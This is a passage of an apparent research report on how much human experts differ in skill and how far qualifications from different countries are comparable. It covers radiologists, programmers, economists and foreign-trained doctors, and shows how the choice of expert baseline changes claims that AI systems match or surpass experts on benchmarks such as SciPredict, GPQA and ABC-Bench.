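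Publications are an imperfect measure of skill too, and they probably exaggerate how much economists' skills differ. A graduate who joins a central bank or a teaching college may have little reason to publish and can end up with no publications. Timing also affects publication counts. Conley, Önder and Torgler (2012), in *Are all High-Skilled Cohorts Created Equal?*, studied 9,368 economics PhD holders and found that those who looked for academic jobs in good years went on to publish more. Conley and Crucini found that later graduates had fewer AER-equivalent papers than earlier ones, at a time when journals were taking longer, accepting fewer papers and receiving longer manuscripts. The decline was less evident when they counted pages.

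Weighting each paper by its journal also introduces errors, because it undervalues many good papers and overvalues many weak ones. The median article in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, which is not one of the five journals economists prize most, receives more citations than 38% of the articles in those five, according to INET's *The Tyranny of the Top Five Journals*.

### Radiologists reading comparable X-rays

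Medicine offers a more direct measure, because a patient either has a disease or doesn't. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied 3,199 radiologists who read 4.7 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals. These hospitals usually give an X-ray to whichever radiologist is on call, so among patients who arrive at the same hospital at similar times, the choice of radiologist is close to random. Large differences in results must therefore come mostly from the radiologists.

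Radiologists differed widely in how often they diagnosed pneumonia and how often they missed it. A radiologist at the 10th percentile diagnosed it in 8.9% of patients, and one at the 90th in 12.3%. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis and a doctor found the disease within the next ten days. By this measure, miss rates ranged from 0.2% of patients at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th.

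A radiologist's diagnosis rate depends partly on how much evidence they require before diagnosing pneumonia, so a high rate doesn't by itself indicate poor skill. A cautious radiologist might report every faint shadow, while an equally skilled colleague might wait for a clear one. The cautious radiologist would have more false alarms but fewer misses. Each extra diagnosis can prevent at most one miss and can't cause one, so if all radiologists were equally skilled, 100 extra diagnoses would come with between 0 and 100 fewer misses.

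In the data, radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it, with about 29 more misses for every 100 extra diagnoses. This can only happen if they were worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

Chan and colleagues then built a model to measure skill and threshold separately. Each patient has an underlying severity, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and has pneumonia if it exceeds a cutoff c. The radiologist sees only a noisy signal of that severity, on the same scale, and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal exceeds a threshold τ. Skill is the correlation α between the signal and the true severity. If a radiologist considers a miss β times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is

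τ = [c − √(1 − α²) × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(β / (1 + β))] / α

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of SDs on the normal curve. A radiologist's diagnosis rate and miss rate together determine α and τ. For most radiologists, lower skill calls for a lower threshold, because someone who can't see clearly has to report more doubtful cases to avoid expensive misses.

The radiologists' skill averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. In the model, about 51 of every 1,000 patients who might have pneumonia do have it. A radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill who weighs misses in the average way would find about 35 of the 51 and raise about 82 false alarms. One at the 90th percentile with the same weighting would find about 46 and raise about 48 false alarms.

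Chan and colleagues found little correlation between radiologists' skill and the rank of their medical school. Older radiologists and those who specialised more in chest X-rays tended to be more skilled. The more skilled radiologists also spent longer on their reports but wrote shorter ones, so effort may explain part of the difference in skill.

These estimates have some weaknesses. Once a patient takes antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether the pneumonia was real, so false alarms have to be estimated with the model. Some patients whose pneumonia was missed may have recovered at home or gone to another hospital. The final diagnosis also depends on the physician who ordered the X-ray, and a radiologist's measured skill includes any help from colleagues. But the main pattern was slightly stronger at the 44 sites where the assignment of patients to radiologists looked most random.

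A much smaller study separates skill from threshold with a standard tool, signal detection analysis. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* compares six examiners who judged whether growths in a salivary gland were malignant. It measures skill by d′, the distance in SDs between the typical signal from a malignant growth and from a benign one:

d′ = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(share of malignant growths called malignant) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(share of benign growths called malignant)

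The examiners' d′ ranged from 0.83 to 2.52. With a threshold that treats both kinds of error equally, the weakest examiner would be right about 66% of the time and the strongest about 90%. The 95% confidence intervals for these two examiners don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. As with the chest X-rays, the two least skilled examiners were also the most inclined to call a growth malignant.

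### Programmers timed on the same task

*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) shows that in a 1966 experiment with twelve professional programmers, the best was 14 times as fast as the worst among those who debugged the same way. Leaving out those who chose a low-level programming language reduces the ratio to 9.5:1. The famous ratio of 28:1 from this experiment is wrong because it pools people who debugged interactively with people who had to wait two hours for each result.

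Even a correct ratio of slowest to fastest is a poor guide to how much people differ, because it tends to grow with the number of people tested. Prechelt collected work times for 614 people, mostly students, on 61 tasks, and compared the median time of the slowest quarter with that of the fastest quarter. The slow group typically took two to three times as long. The standard deviation was about half the average time.

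Working professionals vary about as much. Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* compares 20 experienced developers from Norwegian companies, who each did the same five tasks, and 494 developers on a US training course, who each did the same ten. A typical task took several hours, and developers had to fix and resubmit unacceptable work. The standard deviation of productivity, defined as 1 divided by the time taken, was 40% to 53% of the average in Norway, depending on the task, and 51% to 84% in the United States. Averaged over the tasks, developers at the 90th percentile worked about three times as fast as those at the 10th in Norway and about four and a half times as fast in the United States.

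Some of that spread comes from the same person having good and bad days. Each developer did several tasks, so Jørgensen could separate this variation from lasting differences between people. It made up 36% of the variance in Norway and 37% in the United States, measured on the logarithm of productivity so that a few very fast developers wouldn't dominate. Removing it leaves an SD of roughly 37% of the average in Norway and 50% in the United States. On the lasting differences alone, a developer at the 90th percentile is about 2.5 times as productive as one at the 10th in Norway, and about 3.3 times in the United States.

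Programming skill includes both speed and the ability to write a program that works. Jørgensen also examined 100 professionals from two Eastern European outsourcing companies, who attempted five shorter tasks. On the easiest task 96 of them produced acceptable work, and on the hardest only 15 did. Those 15 worked at similar speeds, with a standard deviation of just 15% of the average. Reporting times only for people who succeed can therefore make a profession look much more uniform than it is.

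### When experience brings skill

GDPval's organisers required four years in the job, and other evaluators also treat years of experience as a sign of skill. But among Jørgensen's programmers, those with more experience were, if anything, slower. The correlation between experience and productivity was −0.22 in Norway, where the sample was too small to rule out zero, and −0.27 in the United States. These results don't support choosing baseliners by years of experience. They also don't show that programmers get worse as they age, since the best may move into management and the US developers all had to use C.

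The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that merely doing a job for years adds little skill, and that people improve through deliberate practice, meaning repeated exercises aimed at a specific weakness, with feedback. James Shanteau, also a psychologist, compared professions and found that experts did well when their tasks were repetitive, fairly predictable and rich in feedback, as in weather forecasting and chess. They did badly when they had to predict human behaviour, as clinical psychologists and parole officers do.

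Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, but in 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. Experts can feel just as confident when either condition is not met.

Radiologists work with reliable cues but often get poor feedback. If a radiologist wrongly reports pneumonia, the patient takes antibiotics and gets better, and nobody learns of the error. If a radiologist misses pneumonia, the patient may return days later and see someone else. Practice still seems to help, since skill rose with age and with the share of a radiologist's work made up of chest X-rays.

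Differences in aptitude may also survive training. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, a research review, notes that US-style residency programmes choose trainees by academic records, letters and a short interview, none of which tests perception. The programmes assume that nearly everyone will reach an acceptable standard with practice. A licence based on that assumption sets a minimum and allows wide variation above it. The review suggests that this selection method may partly explain why radiology's error rate has stayed high for over half a century. However, nobody knows whether the best radiologists started out with better visual skills.

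Programmers get quick feedback on whether their code runs, but seldom learn that a colleague would have finished in half the time. That might explain why experience doesn't make them faster, although Jørgensen leaves the cause open. Research scientists often wait months for a result and rarely find out what would have happened if they had run a different experiment. They have much better opportunities to master the techniques they use every week than to learn to predict the outcomes of other people's experiments, which was their task in SciPredict.

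### Disagreement and error

These comparisons all assume that some answers are better than others. Critics can object that many fields have no agreed measure of skill, so a wide spread between experts may show only that they disagree. Two economists' forecasts of how a higher minimum wage will affect employment next year can be checked against what happens, but if the economists disagree about which of two papers is more important, there may be no fact that makes one of them less skilled.

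Programming might seem open to this objection, since even specialists have struggled to measure it. Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå wrote that nobody yet had a "valid and efficient way to measure programming skill", and tried to build one by giving 65 professionals 19 Java tasks over two days. They used the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between a person's ability θ and a task's difficulty b:

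probability of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

The programmers' results fitted a single scale of ability satisfactorily, and their scores correlated with other indicators of skill as expected. The results would not have fitted one scale if different programmers had been good at unrelated things, or if the tasks had rewarded the markers' personal tastes. Although programmers may disagree about what makes code elegant, much of the spread in their results therefore reflects a real difference in ability.

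Radiologists disagree systematically. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* reports that individual radiologists agree with their own earlier judgements more than with each other's, so their differences aren't just lapses of attention, and each seems to have a personal way of seeing. A consistent personal bias is still a source of error when a later test can settle the diagnosis. Chan and colleagues relied on a second doctor's diagnosis, which is also a judgement, but their results held when they counted only misses serious enough to put the patient in hospital.

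The objection that differences between experts may reflect graders' taste is strongest for research quality, where editors and referees decide what counts as good. It also applies to AI tests with human graders, such as GDPval, where graders often disagreed about whose work was better. Evaluators can partly check for this by splitting each expert's work in two and having different graders mark each half. If the same experts score highest in both halves, they are probably better in a way that most graders recognise. If the ranking changes completely, the differences in scores are mostly noise or taste.

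### What a dozen recruits might miss

The table compares the three professions. The radiologists' shares of pneumonia found come from the example of 1,000 patients, and their miss rates are Chan and colleagues' estimates from the hospital records. Both SDs for radiologists assume a roughly normal spread.

| Group | Measure | 10th percentile compared with 90th | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| US radiologists | Share of pneumonia cases found | 69% and 90% | About 8 percentage points |
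| US radiologists | Patients sent home with missed pneumonia | 0.2% and 1.8% (90th is worst) | About 0.6 percentage points |
| Norwegian programmers | Speed on the same task | About 3 times as fast at the 90th | 40–53% of the average |
| US programmers | Speed on the same task | About 4.5 times as fast at the 90th | 51–84% of the average |
| North American economics PhDs | AER-equivalent papers after six years | Median near zero; only the top 10–20% on course for tenure | Not informative, because so many are at or near zero |

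A random sample of 12 radiologists would give a fairly good estimate of the average share of pneumonia cases the profession finds, with a standard error of 2 to 3 percentage points. For 12 US programmers doing one task, the standard error would be about 18% of the average speed.

A small random sample can miss the best people in a profession. A random dozen has a 28% chance (0.9<sup>12</sup>) of including nobody from the top tenth, and a 54% chance of including nobody from the top twentieth. If a fifth of economics PhD graduates become successful researchers, 7% of random dozens would contain none of them, and if a tenth do, 28% would. An evaluator could then report that a model had beaten every economics PhD holder tested, without having tested a successful researcher.

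## How far qualifications from different countries are comparable

The studies of economists, radiologists and programmers mostly compared people who had trained or worked in the same country, but evaluators often recruit from several countries. SciPredict, for example, tested scientists from the United States, Argentina and Britain. Governments have a system for comparing foreign degrees, but it doesn't compare graduates' skill.

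### What official recognition compares

More than 50 countries have joined the Lisbon Recognition Convention, a 1997 treaty of the Council of Europe and UNESCO. A member country must recognise a degree from another member unless it can show that the degree differs substantially from its own equivalent. National recognition centres advise universities and employers on individual cases by assessing the degree rather than testing its holder. They typically check whether the awarding institution was accredited, how long the course lasted, its level, and what the degree entitles its holder to do in the country that awarded it, such as start a doctorate.

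The European Qualifications Framework sorts qualifications into eight levels according to what their holders should know and be able to do. Doctorates are at level 8, which requires knowledge "at the most advanced frontier of a field of work or study". Each country assigns its own qualifications to these levels, and it places whole types of degree at once, so a doctorate is at level 8 whether the thesis was brilliant or barely passed.

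This works well for its purpose of letting people study and work abroad. A Portuguese biologist who applies for a research job in Norway needs the employer to accept a Portuguese doctorate as a doctorate. Evaluators who describe their baseliners as having "a PhD or equivalent" have established about as much as a recognition centre would. They haven't established that people with equivalent degrees would get similar scores, and most of the direct evidence on that comes from undergraduates.

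### One computer science exam in four countries

A team led by Prashant Loyalka, an education researcher at Stanford University, compared final-year computer science students in China, India, Russia and the United States. According to the World Bank's *Who Trains the Best Computer Scientists?*, by members of the team, they identified degree courses in the other three countries with similar requirements and content to American ones, and drew nationally representative samples of institutions. Within those institutions, they picked departments and classes at random and tested every final-year student. The two-hour exam, from the American testing organisation ETS, covers subjects such as programming, algorithms and software engineering.

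*Computer science college seniors in U.S. outperform peers* (Stanford News, 2019) describes a study in which researchers tested 678 seniors in China, 364 in India and 551 in Russia, and compared them with 6,847 American seniors whose results ETS already had. The American average was 0.76 to 0.88 standard deviations higher than those of the other three countries, which did not differ significantly from one another. The average American student outscored about 80% of the students in the other countries.

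The gap was similar at elite institutions. Students at top American universities scored about 0.85 standard deviations higher than students at top universities elsewhere, who did about as well as students at ordinary American universities. An evaluator who recruited only from each country's most famous universities would therefore still get groups of unequal skill.

Language and immigration don't seem to explain the American lead. Campus Technology's *U.S. College Seniors Beat Peers from China, India, Russia on CS Exam* (2019) reports that students took the exam in the language of their classes, so it was translated for China and Russia. The lead also remained when the team counted only the 89.1% of American students who named English alone as their best language. Loyalka told Perry, in *U.S. Students Have Achieved World Domination in Computer Science Skills* (2019), that American departments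 are older and spend much more per student. A difference in motivation is harder to rule out, because the American scores came from existing records and the others from a special study.

Scores overlap considerably despite the gap between averages. If scores in each country are normally distributed with the same spread, and the averages are 0.84 SD apart, a randomly chosen student from one of the other three countries would beat a randomly chosen American about 28% of the time. The other three countries also produce many more computer science graduates, about 417,000 a year combined compared with 65,000 in the United States, according to Perry. On the same assumptions, the number of graduates above a given score would be roughly as follows.

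| Score on the exam | American graduates per year | Graduates per year from China, India and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Above the American average | 32,500 | 83,000 |
| More than 1 SD above it | 10,300 | 13,700 |
| More than 2 SD above it | 1,500 | 900 |

Most of the people who score above the American average are therefore not American. The last row depends heavily on the exact shape of the distribution and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The first row is more reliable, because it follows almost directly from the 80% figure. An evaluator who wants skilled computer scientists has good reason to recruit in all four countries, as long as they can identify skill by something other than the degree.

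### What students gain during the degree

An exam in the final year can't show whether students learned their skills at university or already had them when they arrived. In a second study, Loyalka's team looked at this by testing more than 30,000 computer science and electrical engineering students in China, India and Russia at different points in their degrees. *STEM Student Learning across Countries* (Loyalka, Liu and Chirikov, 2021) summarises the results. The tests covered mathematics, physics and critical thinking, meaning the ability to evaluate evidence, build valid arguments and tell a cause from an explanation. The team could also compare the students' critical thinking with that of Americans who had taken an ETS test.

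New university students in China and the United States were about equally good at critical thinking, and much better than those in India and Russia. American students then improved, mostly in their last two years, while Chinese, Indian and Russian students made almost no progress in the first two years and got worse in the last two, according to Stanford SCCEI's *University Education in China*. In mathematics and physics, Chinese students began well ahead of Indian and Russian students but made no progress in their first two years, and some of their scores fell. Indian students improved in both subjects and Russian students improved in mathematics, so the Chinese lead shrank.

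Elite universities in China, India and Russia admitted stronger students than other universities but didn't improve their skills any faster. A degree from one of them is therefore largely evidence that the holder was admitted. Loyalka told Times Higher Education (*Many science courses 'fail to improve critical thinking'*, 2021) that students in China were "virtually guaranteed" to pass their classes and graduate on time. Employers therefore judge applicants by the university they attended, and students have less reason to work hard once admitted.

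Another possible explanation is that final-year students didn't try as hard on a test that had no effect on their degree. Effort is closely related to scores on such tests. Cortellini and Dawber report the results of 120,915 students in six countries who took the CLA+, another critical thinking test. One part asks students to write an answer based on a set of documents. Among students finishing their degrees, those who said they had made "a little effort" on this part averaged 1,000 points, while those who reported their best effort averaged 1,174. The difference is slightly more than 1 SD, as large as the gaps between countries in the computer science study.

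Effort probably explains only part of that gap, because students who find a test easy may enjoy it more and keep going. But students finishing university scored on average only 11 points higher on the whole CLA+ than those starting it. A modest drop in effort over four years could hide a gain of that size or turn it into an apparent loss. The falling scores in China, India and Russia are therefore weaker evidence about what universities teach than they seem.

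The CLA+ results also give some idea of how much graduates differ between countries. In *Conclusions and prospects*, the last chapter of an OECD book about the test, Van Damme reports that 70% of students finishing their degrees in one country reached the "proficient" level or higher, compared with 45% in another (the book doesn't name either country). If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both countries, this implies a gap of about 0.65 SD, which is not far below the American lead in computer science. Van Damme still describes the differences between countries as small, and much smaller than international university rankings suggest.

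Neither figure is a reliable estimate for a whole country, because only Finland's sample was close to representative. The British group included 155 students near the end of their degrees. The overall variation among graduates is a more dependable finding. About half of those finishing university scored in the bottom two of five levels, and Van Damme concludes that a degree doesn't reliably signal the critical thinking that employers expect.

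### Graduates in the OECD's survey of adults

The OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills tested literacy, numeracy and problem solving in representative samples of adults from 31 countries and economies. People who had finished their education decades earlier took the same test as recent graduates. Literacy here means finding, understanding and evaluating information in texts, some of them long and full of distractions.

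Among 25- to 64-year-olds with a tertiary qualification, average literacy ranged from 249 points in Chile to 314 in Finland, with an average of 283 across OECD countries, according to OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*. OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives a standard deviation of 55 points for all adults, so Finnish graduates averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above Chilean ones. Chilean graduates also scored well below the average for all Finnish adults (297) and only 9 points above the average for Swedish adults who had not finished upper secondary school (240).

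A qualification is a better guide to how a person compares with others in the same country than with people in other countries. In literacy, Chilean graduates scored 35 points above the average Chilean adult, and Finnish graduates scored 17 points above the average Finn. Employers who prefer graduates select for literacy at least as effectively in Santiago as in Helsinki, but from a population with a much lower average.

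Chile and Finland are the two extremes, and most countries are much closer together. "Tertiary" covers everything from short vocational diplomas to doctorates, so part of the gap may come from different mixes of qualifications. The survey groups people by where they live, not where they studied. General literacy is also only a small part of what makes someone a good chemist. The survey shows that people with officially similar qualifications can have very different basic skills, but the gap between Chilean and Finnish chemists could be much smaller or larger than 1.2 SD.

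The language of the test also affects such results. In the United States, the Migration Policy Institute found that immigrant graduates were 22 percentage points behind American-born graduates in literacy but only 11 points behind in numeracy. Numeracy questions depend less on reading, so much of the literacy gap probably reflects reading in a second language. The numeracy gap suggests that language isn't the whole explanation, although numeracy questions also contain some text.

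### Comparing graduates by what migrants earn

The widest comparison of graduates uses pay instead of a test. Martellini, Schoellman and Sockin (2024), in *The Global Distribution of College Graduate Quality*, estimate what graduates of about 2,800 universities in 48 countries would earn if they all worked in the same labour market. Their data come from Glassdoor, where users report their pay, and often upload a CV, to see what others earn.

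A direct comparison of salaries would mislead, because the same engineer usually earns more in London than in Delhi. An earlier draft of the study, Martellini, Schoellman and Sockin's *Alma Mater Matters* (2021), sets out the solution. It treats a worker's pay as the product of three influences, which become a sum when written in logarithms:

log(pay) = z + q + ε

Here z is the effect of the country where the person works, q is the average quality of graduates from that person's university, and ε is how far the person is above or below that average. Employers observe only the total. People who have worked in two countries allow the parts to be separated, because moving changes z but not q or ε.

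Suppose graduates of an Indian university who stay in India earn $20,000 on average, and graduates of a British university who stay in Britain earn $50,000. Other graduates of the Indian university move to Britain, and their pay rises from $30,000 to $60,000.

1. The movers' pay doubled when they changed countries, so working in Britain rather than India multiplies pay by two.
2. The Indian graduates who stayed at home would therefore earn about $40,000 in Britain.
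3. British graduates earn $50,000 there, so by this measure they are worth 25% more than the Indian graduates.

Comparing only the people who stayed would have put the British graduates 150% ahead. Comparing the movers with the British would have put the Indian graduates 20% ahead, because the movers earned 50% more than their classmates before they left. The researchers therefore need both groups. In practice, they estimate z for every country using everyone who reported pay in more than one country. They then subtract it from each worker's pay and average the remainder by university, after adjusting for experience, subject, year and how unusual the migrants are.

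The result is that graduates of universities in the richest countries have about 50% more "human capital" (skill as the labour market values it) than graduates of universities in the poorest. In a summary of the work, Martellini, Schoellman and Sockin (2024) report an elasticity of 0.21 between graduates' pay and national output per worker, so graduates from a country with twice the output per worker would earn about 16% more in the same market. In Brazil, Egypt and Nigeria, almost no university's graduates rank above those of the bottom quarter of American universities.

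India has some of the highest-ranked universities in the world by this measure, despite a low national average. *Comparing colleges—and their students—across the globe* (Horwich, 2022) reports that ten of the top 20 in the March 2022 version were Indian technical institutes. The Indian Institute of Technology in Ropar came first, while Stanford was 61st and Yale 66th. A conventional ranking, based on measures other than graduates' pay, puts most of the ten Indian institutes between 500th and 1,000th.

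Individual places in the list mean little. In the draft from seven months earlier, Ropar wasn't in the top 100, and the university in first place had pay data from only 55 graduates. IIT Madras came 99th in the same draft, far behind several other IITs. But the IITs as a group did well in both versions, so their high position probably isn't due to chance.

This seems to conflict with the computer science exam, in which students at elite Indian institutions only matched ordinary American students. That may be partly because the exam's "elite" group included more institutions than the handful at the top of the pay ranking. Pay also depends on things that a two-hour exam doesn't test, such as ambition, spoken English and willingness to take jobs in well-paid industries. Both results could be accurate, but ranking Indian and American programmers by pay would define skill differently from ranking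 them by exam score.

Pay has other weaknesses as a measure. The method assumes that employers pay people what they are worth, and that skills are equally useful after a move. The researchers tested these assumptions, for example by comparing people only with others in the same job or firm, and the link between national wealth and graduates' pay remained. A bigger concern in some countries is that the pay of Glassdoor's users may not be typical of graduates. Where the draft compares their pay with official or survey data, American users earned close to what other American graduates did, but Chinese users earned about twice as much as other Chinese graduates. That comparison covered just 155 graduates of three universities, so the Chinese results deserve particular caution.

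The ranking also reflects both how good students were when they enrolled and what the university taught them. Lee and Lee (2025) find that graduates' earnings in the same data rise with a university's ranking and its number of teachers per student. Better teaching could explain this pattern, but so could well-funded universities attracting the best applicants. The distinction hardly matters to an evaluator choosing baseliners, because the aim is to find people who are skilled now.

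### Graduate school and doctorates

These figures describe where people took their first degree. About a quarter of the workers who studied outside the United States also had a graduate degree, which let the 2021 draft estimate the effects of the two degrees separately. The table converts the draft's results into the extra pay associated with each group of universities, compared with universities outside the world's top 2,000.

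| World ranking of the university | Extra pay for a first degree there | Extra pay for a graduate degree there |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 56% | 23% |
| 21–50 | 43% | 10% |
| 51–100 | 39% | 6% |
| 101–250 | 31% | 3% |
| 251–500 | 22% | 4% |
| 501–1,000 | 18% | 5% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 12% | 4% |

Outside the top 50 or so universities, where someone went to graduate school made little difference to pay once the researchers accounted for where they took their first degree. This doesn't establish that doctorates are more alike than first degrees, because the graduate degrees include master's degrees, law degrees and MBAs, and doctorates are probably a small share of them. Many people with doctorates also take university jobs, where pay depends heavily on seniority and much less on the quality of their research. The table also sorts universities by rank rather than by country, so it doesn't compare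 a typical Argentine doctorate with a typical American one.

No study seems to have given PhD holders from several countries a common test. Such a test would settle how comparable their doctorates are. Between 2008 and 2013, the OECD tried out an international test of what students learn in their first degrees, but it did not publish the results or go on to a full study. A test for doctorates would be harder to design because they are more specialised.

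### Doctors who trained abroad

Medicine comes closest to a common test of experts, because regulators require more than a recognised foreign degree. Britain has long required many foreign-trained doctors to pass two exams, known as PLAB, meant to show that they are as capable as a British graduate after a year of work. *PLAB and UK graduates' performance on MRCP(UK) and MRCGP examinations* (McManus and Wakeford, 2014) checked this by following thousands of doctors into the later exams for hospital physicians and general practitioners.

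The doctors who had entered through PLAB did much worse on average than British graduates. They were 0.9 to 1.4 SD behind on the three exams for hospital physicians. On the exams for general practitioners, they were 1.0 SD behind on the written paper and 1.8 SD behind on the clinical one, in which candidates talk to actors playing patients. The clinical gap may partly reflect accent, unfamiliarity with British general practice or examiner bias. Those factors explain less well the gap on machine-marked papers, which was still about 1 SD.

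In American hospitals, however, patients of foreign-trained doctors were slightly less likely to die than patients of American-trained doctors. In *Quality of care delivered by general internists in US hospitals who graduated from foreign versus US medical schools*, Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues (2017) studied about 1.2 million hospital admissions of people aged 65 or over. They compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for how ill the patients were. Within 30 days, 11.2% of the foreign-trained doctors' patients had died, compared with 11.6% of the American-trained doctors' patients. The pattern was similar for doctors who work hospital shifts and so have little choice over which patients they treat.

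Selection probably explains much of the contrast. Before they could practise in the United States, the foreign-trained doctors generally had to pass the American licensing exams, compete with American graduates for a hospital training post, and complete several years of training there. Their foreign degree was therefore only part of their preparation for treating the patients in the study. Exams and death rates also measure different things, and a doctor can have gaps in knowledge that rarely matter for patients on an ordinary ward. Medical degrees may not be equivalent, as the British result suggests, but the American result is a reason not to assume that a particular foreign-trained doctor is worse.

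### Why a country's average says little about a recruit

Horwich notes that university graduates who leave developing countries earn about 50% more than those who stay, even before they leave. This advantage is about as large as the gap between graduates of the richest and poorest countries. Martellini and colleagues report that immigrant graduates earn about 25% more than locally educated ones in the United States, Britain and Hong Kong, but less in Italy, Denmark and Saudi Arabia.

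Knowing which university an emigrant attended doesn't remove the problem. In the 2021 draft, emigrants came from universities only slightly better, if at all, than those of the people who stayed, but they were mostly the higher earners among their university's graduates. Emigrants from India earned about 51% more than expected for their university, those from Colombia 40% more and those from Argentina 30% more. Emigrants from Britain earned 3% more, and those from Germany earned less than expected.

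People with similar backgrounds also differ widely. In one version of the draft's model, a worker's university, subject, experience and a few other factors accounted for only 36% of the variation in pay. The rest came from differences between people who matched on these factors, as well as from luck and reporting errors.

Adjusting a comparison between AI and experts for these gaps therefore requires knowing more than the experts' nationalities. SciPredict lists its baseliners' countries of origin, but not where they studied or where they live now. An Argentine scientist in that group could have earned a doctorate in Buenos Aires and still work there, or have left after a first degree and trained at Stanford.

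## How a different group of experts would change a claim

On the computer science exam, American undergraduates scored about 0.8 standard deviations (SD) higher on average than undergraduates in China, India and Russia. If two groups of experts differed by that much, the same AI score could support very different claims. The calculations below only illustrate this, because nobody seems to have measured the gap between groups of experts.

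### From a skill gap to a percentile

Assume that both groups take the same test under the same conditions, and that scores in each group are normally distributed with the same SD. An AI system that scores z SDs above the stronger group's average then has this percentile in the weaker group:

percentile = 100 × Φ(z + gap)

Here Φ gives the share of a normal population below a given point. If a system scores at the stronger group's average, z is 0 and Φ(0.8) is 0.79, so the system is at the 79th percentile of the weaker group. One evaluator could correctly report that AI "matches the average expert" and another, using the weaker group, that it "beats almost four experts in five".

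| AI's percentile in the stronger group | AI's percentile in the weaker group |
|---|---|
| 21 | 50 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 84 | 96 |
| 98 | Over 99 |

As with the bar exam percentiles, the choice of group matters far less for a result near the top than for one in the middle.

### From a skill gap to a score

The Rasch model, which fitted the Java programmers' results, can estimate how the baseline would change. It puts the chance of a correct answer at 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>). A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% for someone one unit more able and 27% for someone one unit less able.

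Suppose all the questions are equally hard, one SD of skill equals one unit on the Rasch scale, and the average member of the stronger group gets half the questions right. The average member of the weaker group, who is 0.8 units less able, then gets 1/(1 + e<sup>0.8</sup>), or 31%, right. An AI that scores 40% would be 10 points below the stronger group's baseline and 9 points above the weaker group's.

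The least certain assumption is that one SD equals one unit. If an SD were half a unit, the weaker group's baseline would be 40%, and if it were one and a half units, the baseline would be 23%. The 31% figure also depends on everyone in the group being average. If individuals vary around that average by one SD, the group scores about 34%. The model doesn't include lucky guesses, which matter on multiple-choice tests.

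### When the choice changes the verdict

Sometimes the AI is so far ahead that no plausible change of experts would matter. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology test in which one task is to write code that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. Nine biologists, each with a PhD or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of Python, averaged 0.20 out of 1 on this task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got full marks in all ten of their runs, so a stronger group of biologists could at best have tied with them.

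At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AI went from beating the typical contestant to matching the best ones within a year. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, but five contestants had full marks. Similarly, GPT-5 had beaten the average of Mercor's accountants but not the top result. In July 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported the first perfect score by an AI model. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had full marks (InternetUA, 2026: *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*). The model therefore did at least as well as whichever contestant an evaluator chooses as the standard. The perfect score doesn't show that it is better than those seven, because the contest had no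 harder problems that might have separated them.

For scores below the ceiling, the Rasch model gives a rough idea of how secure an AI's lead is. If the AI scores a and the experts score h, the experts would need this much more skill to catch up:

extra skill = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(h / (1 − h))

The table applies this formula to four results, again treating one SD as one unit. For SciPredict, it uses the accuracy that Sehwag and colleagues measured in predicting experimental results, which was 20% for scientists and 26% for the best model.

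| Test | Expert baseline | Best AI score | Baseline if the experts were 0.8 SD stronger | Extra skill needed to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPredict | 20% | 26% | 36% | 0.3 SD |
| AI Security Institute, biology | 38% | About 61% | 58% | 0.9 SD |
| GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's recruits | 69.7% | 96% | 84% | 2.3 SD |
| ABC-Bench, robot task | 20% | 100% | 36% | They could only tie |

Gaps of around 1 SD between groups with similar qualifications are common enough to take seriously. On this calculation, a somewhat stronger group of scientists would have beaten every model on SciPredict, though they might have gained less because nobody can predict the results of many of those experiments. The lead that the AI Security Institute described with the words "far surpassed" would shrink to about three points. Models would still lead on GPQA.

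Open-ended work usually has no upper limit on quality, so whether AI counts as expert-level can keep changing as the human standard rises. In TasteVal, which tests skill at designing AI experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best of two or more recruited experts per task. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) uses a much harder standard, the best published human result, which may reflect years of work by many research groups. Only 10 of 72 combinations of AI agent, reference material and task matched or beat that result, and eight of those 10 were on one task, recognising emotions in online comments. On a forecasting task, the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than the human record. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so the human standard can't explain the whole difference in results.

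The result can also depend on how clearly the task defines success. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four TasteVal tasks without telling the models how the results would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12, slightly more efficient than the best experts, to 0.54, about half as efficient. The experts had known the scoring rule, so the second comparison is unfair to the model. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance. Experts would need to attempt the tasks without the scoring rule too before anyone could say who does them better.

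### Which expert to choose

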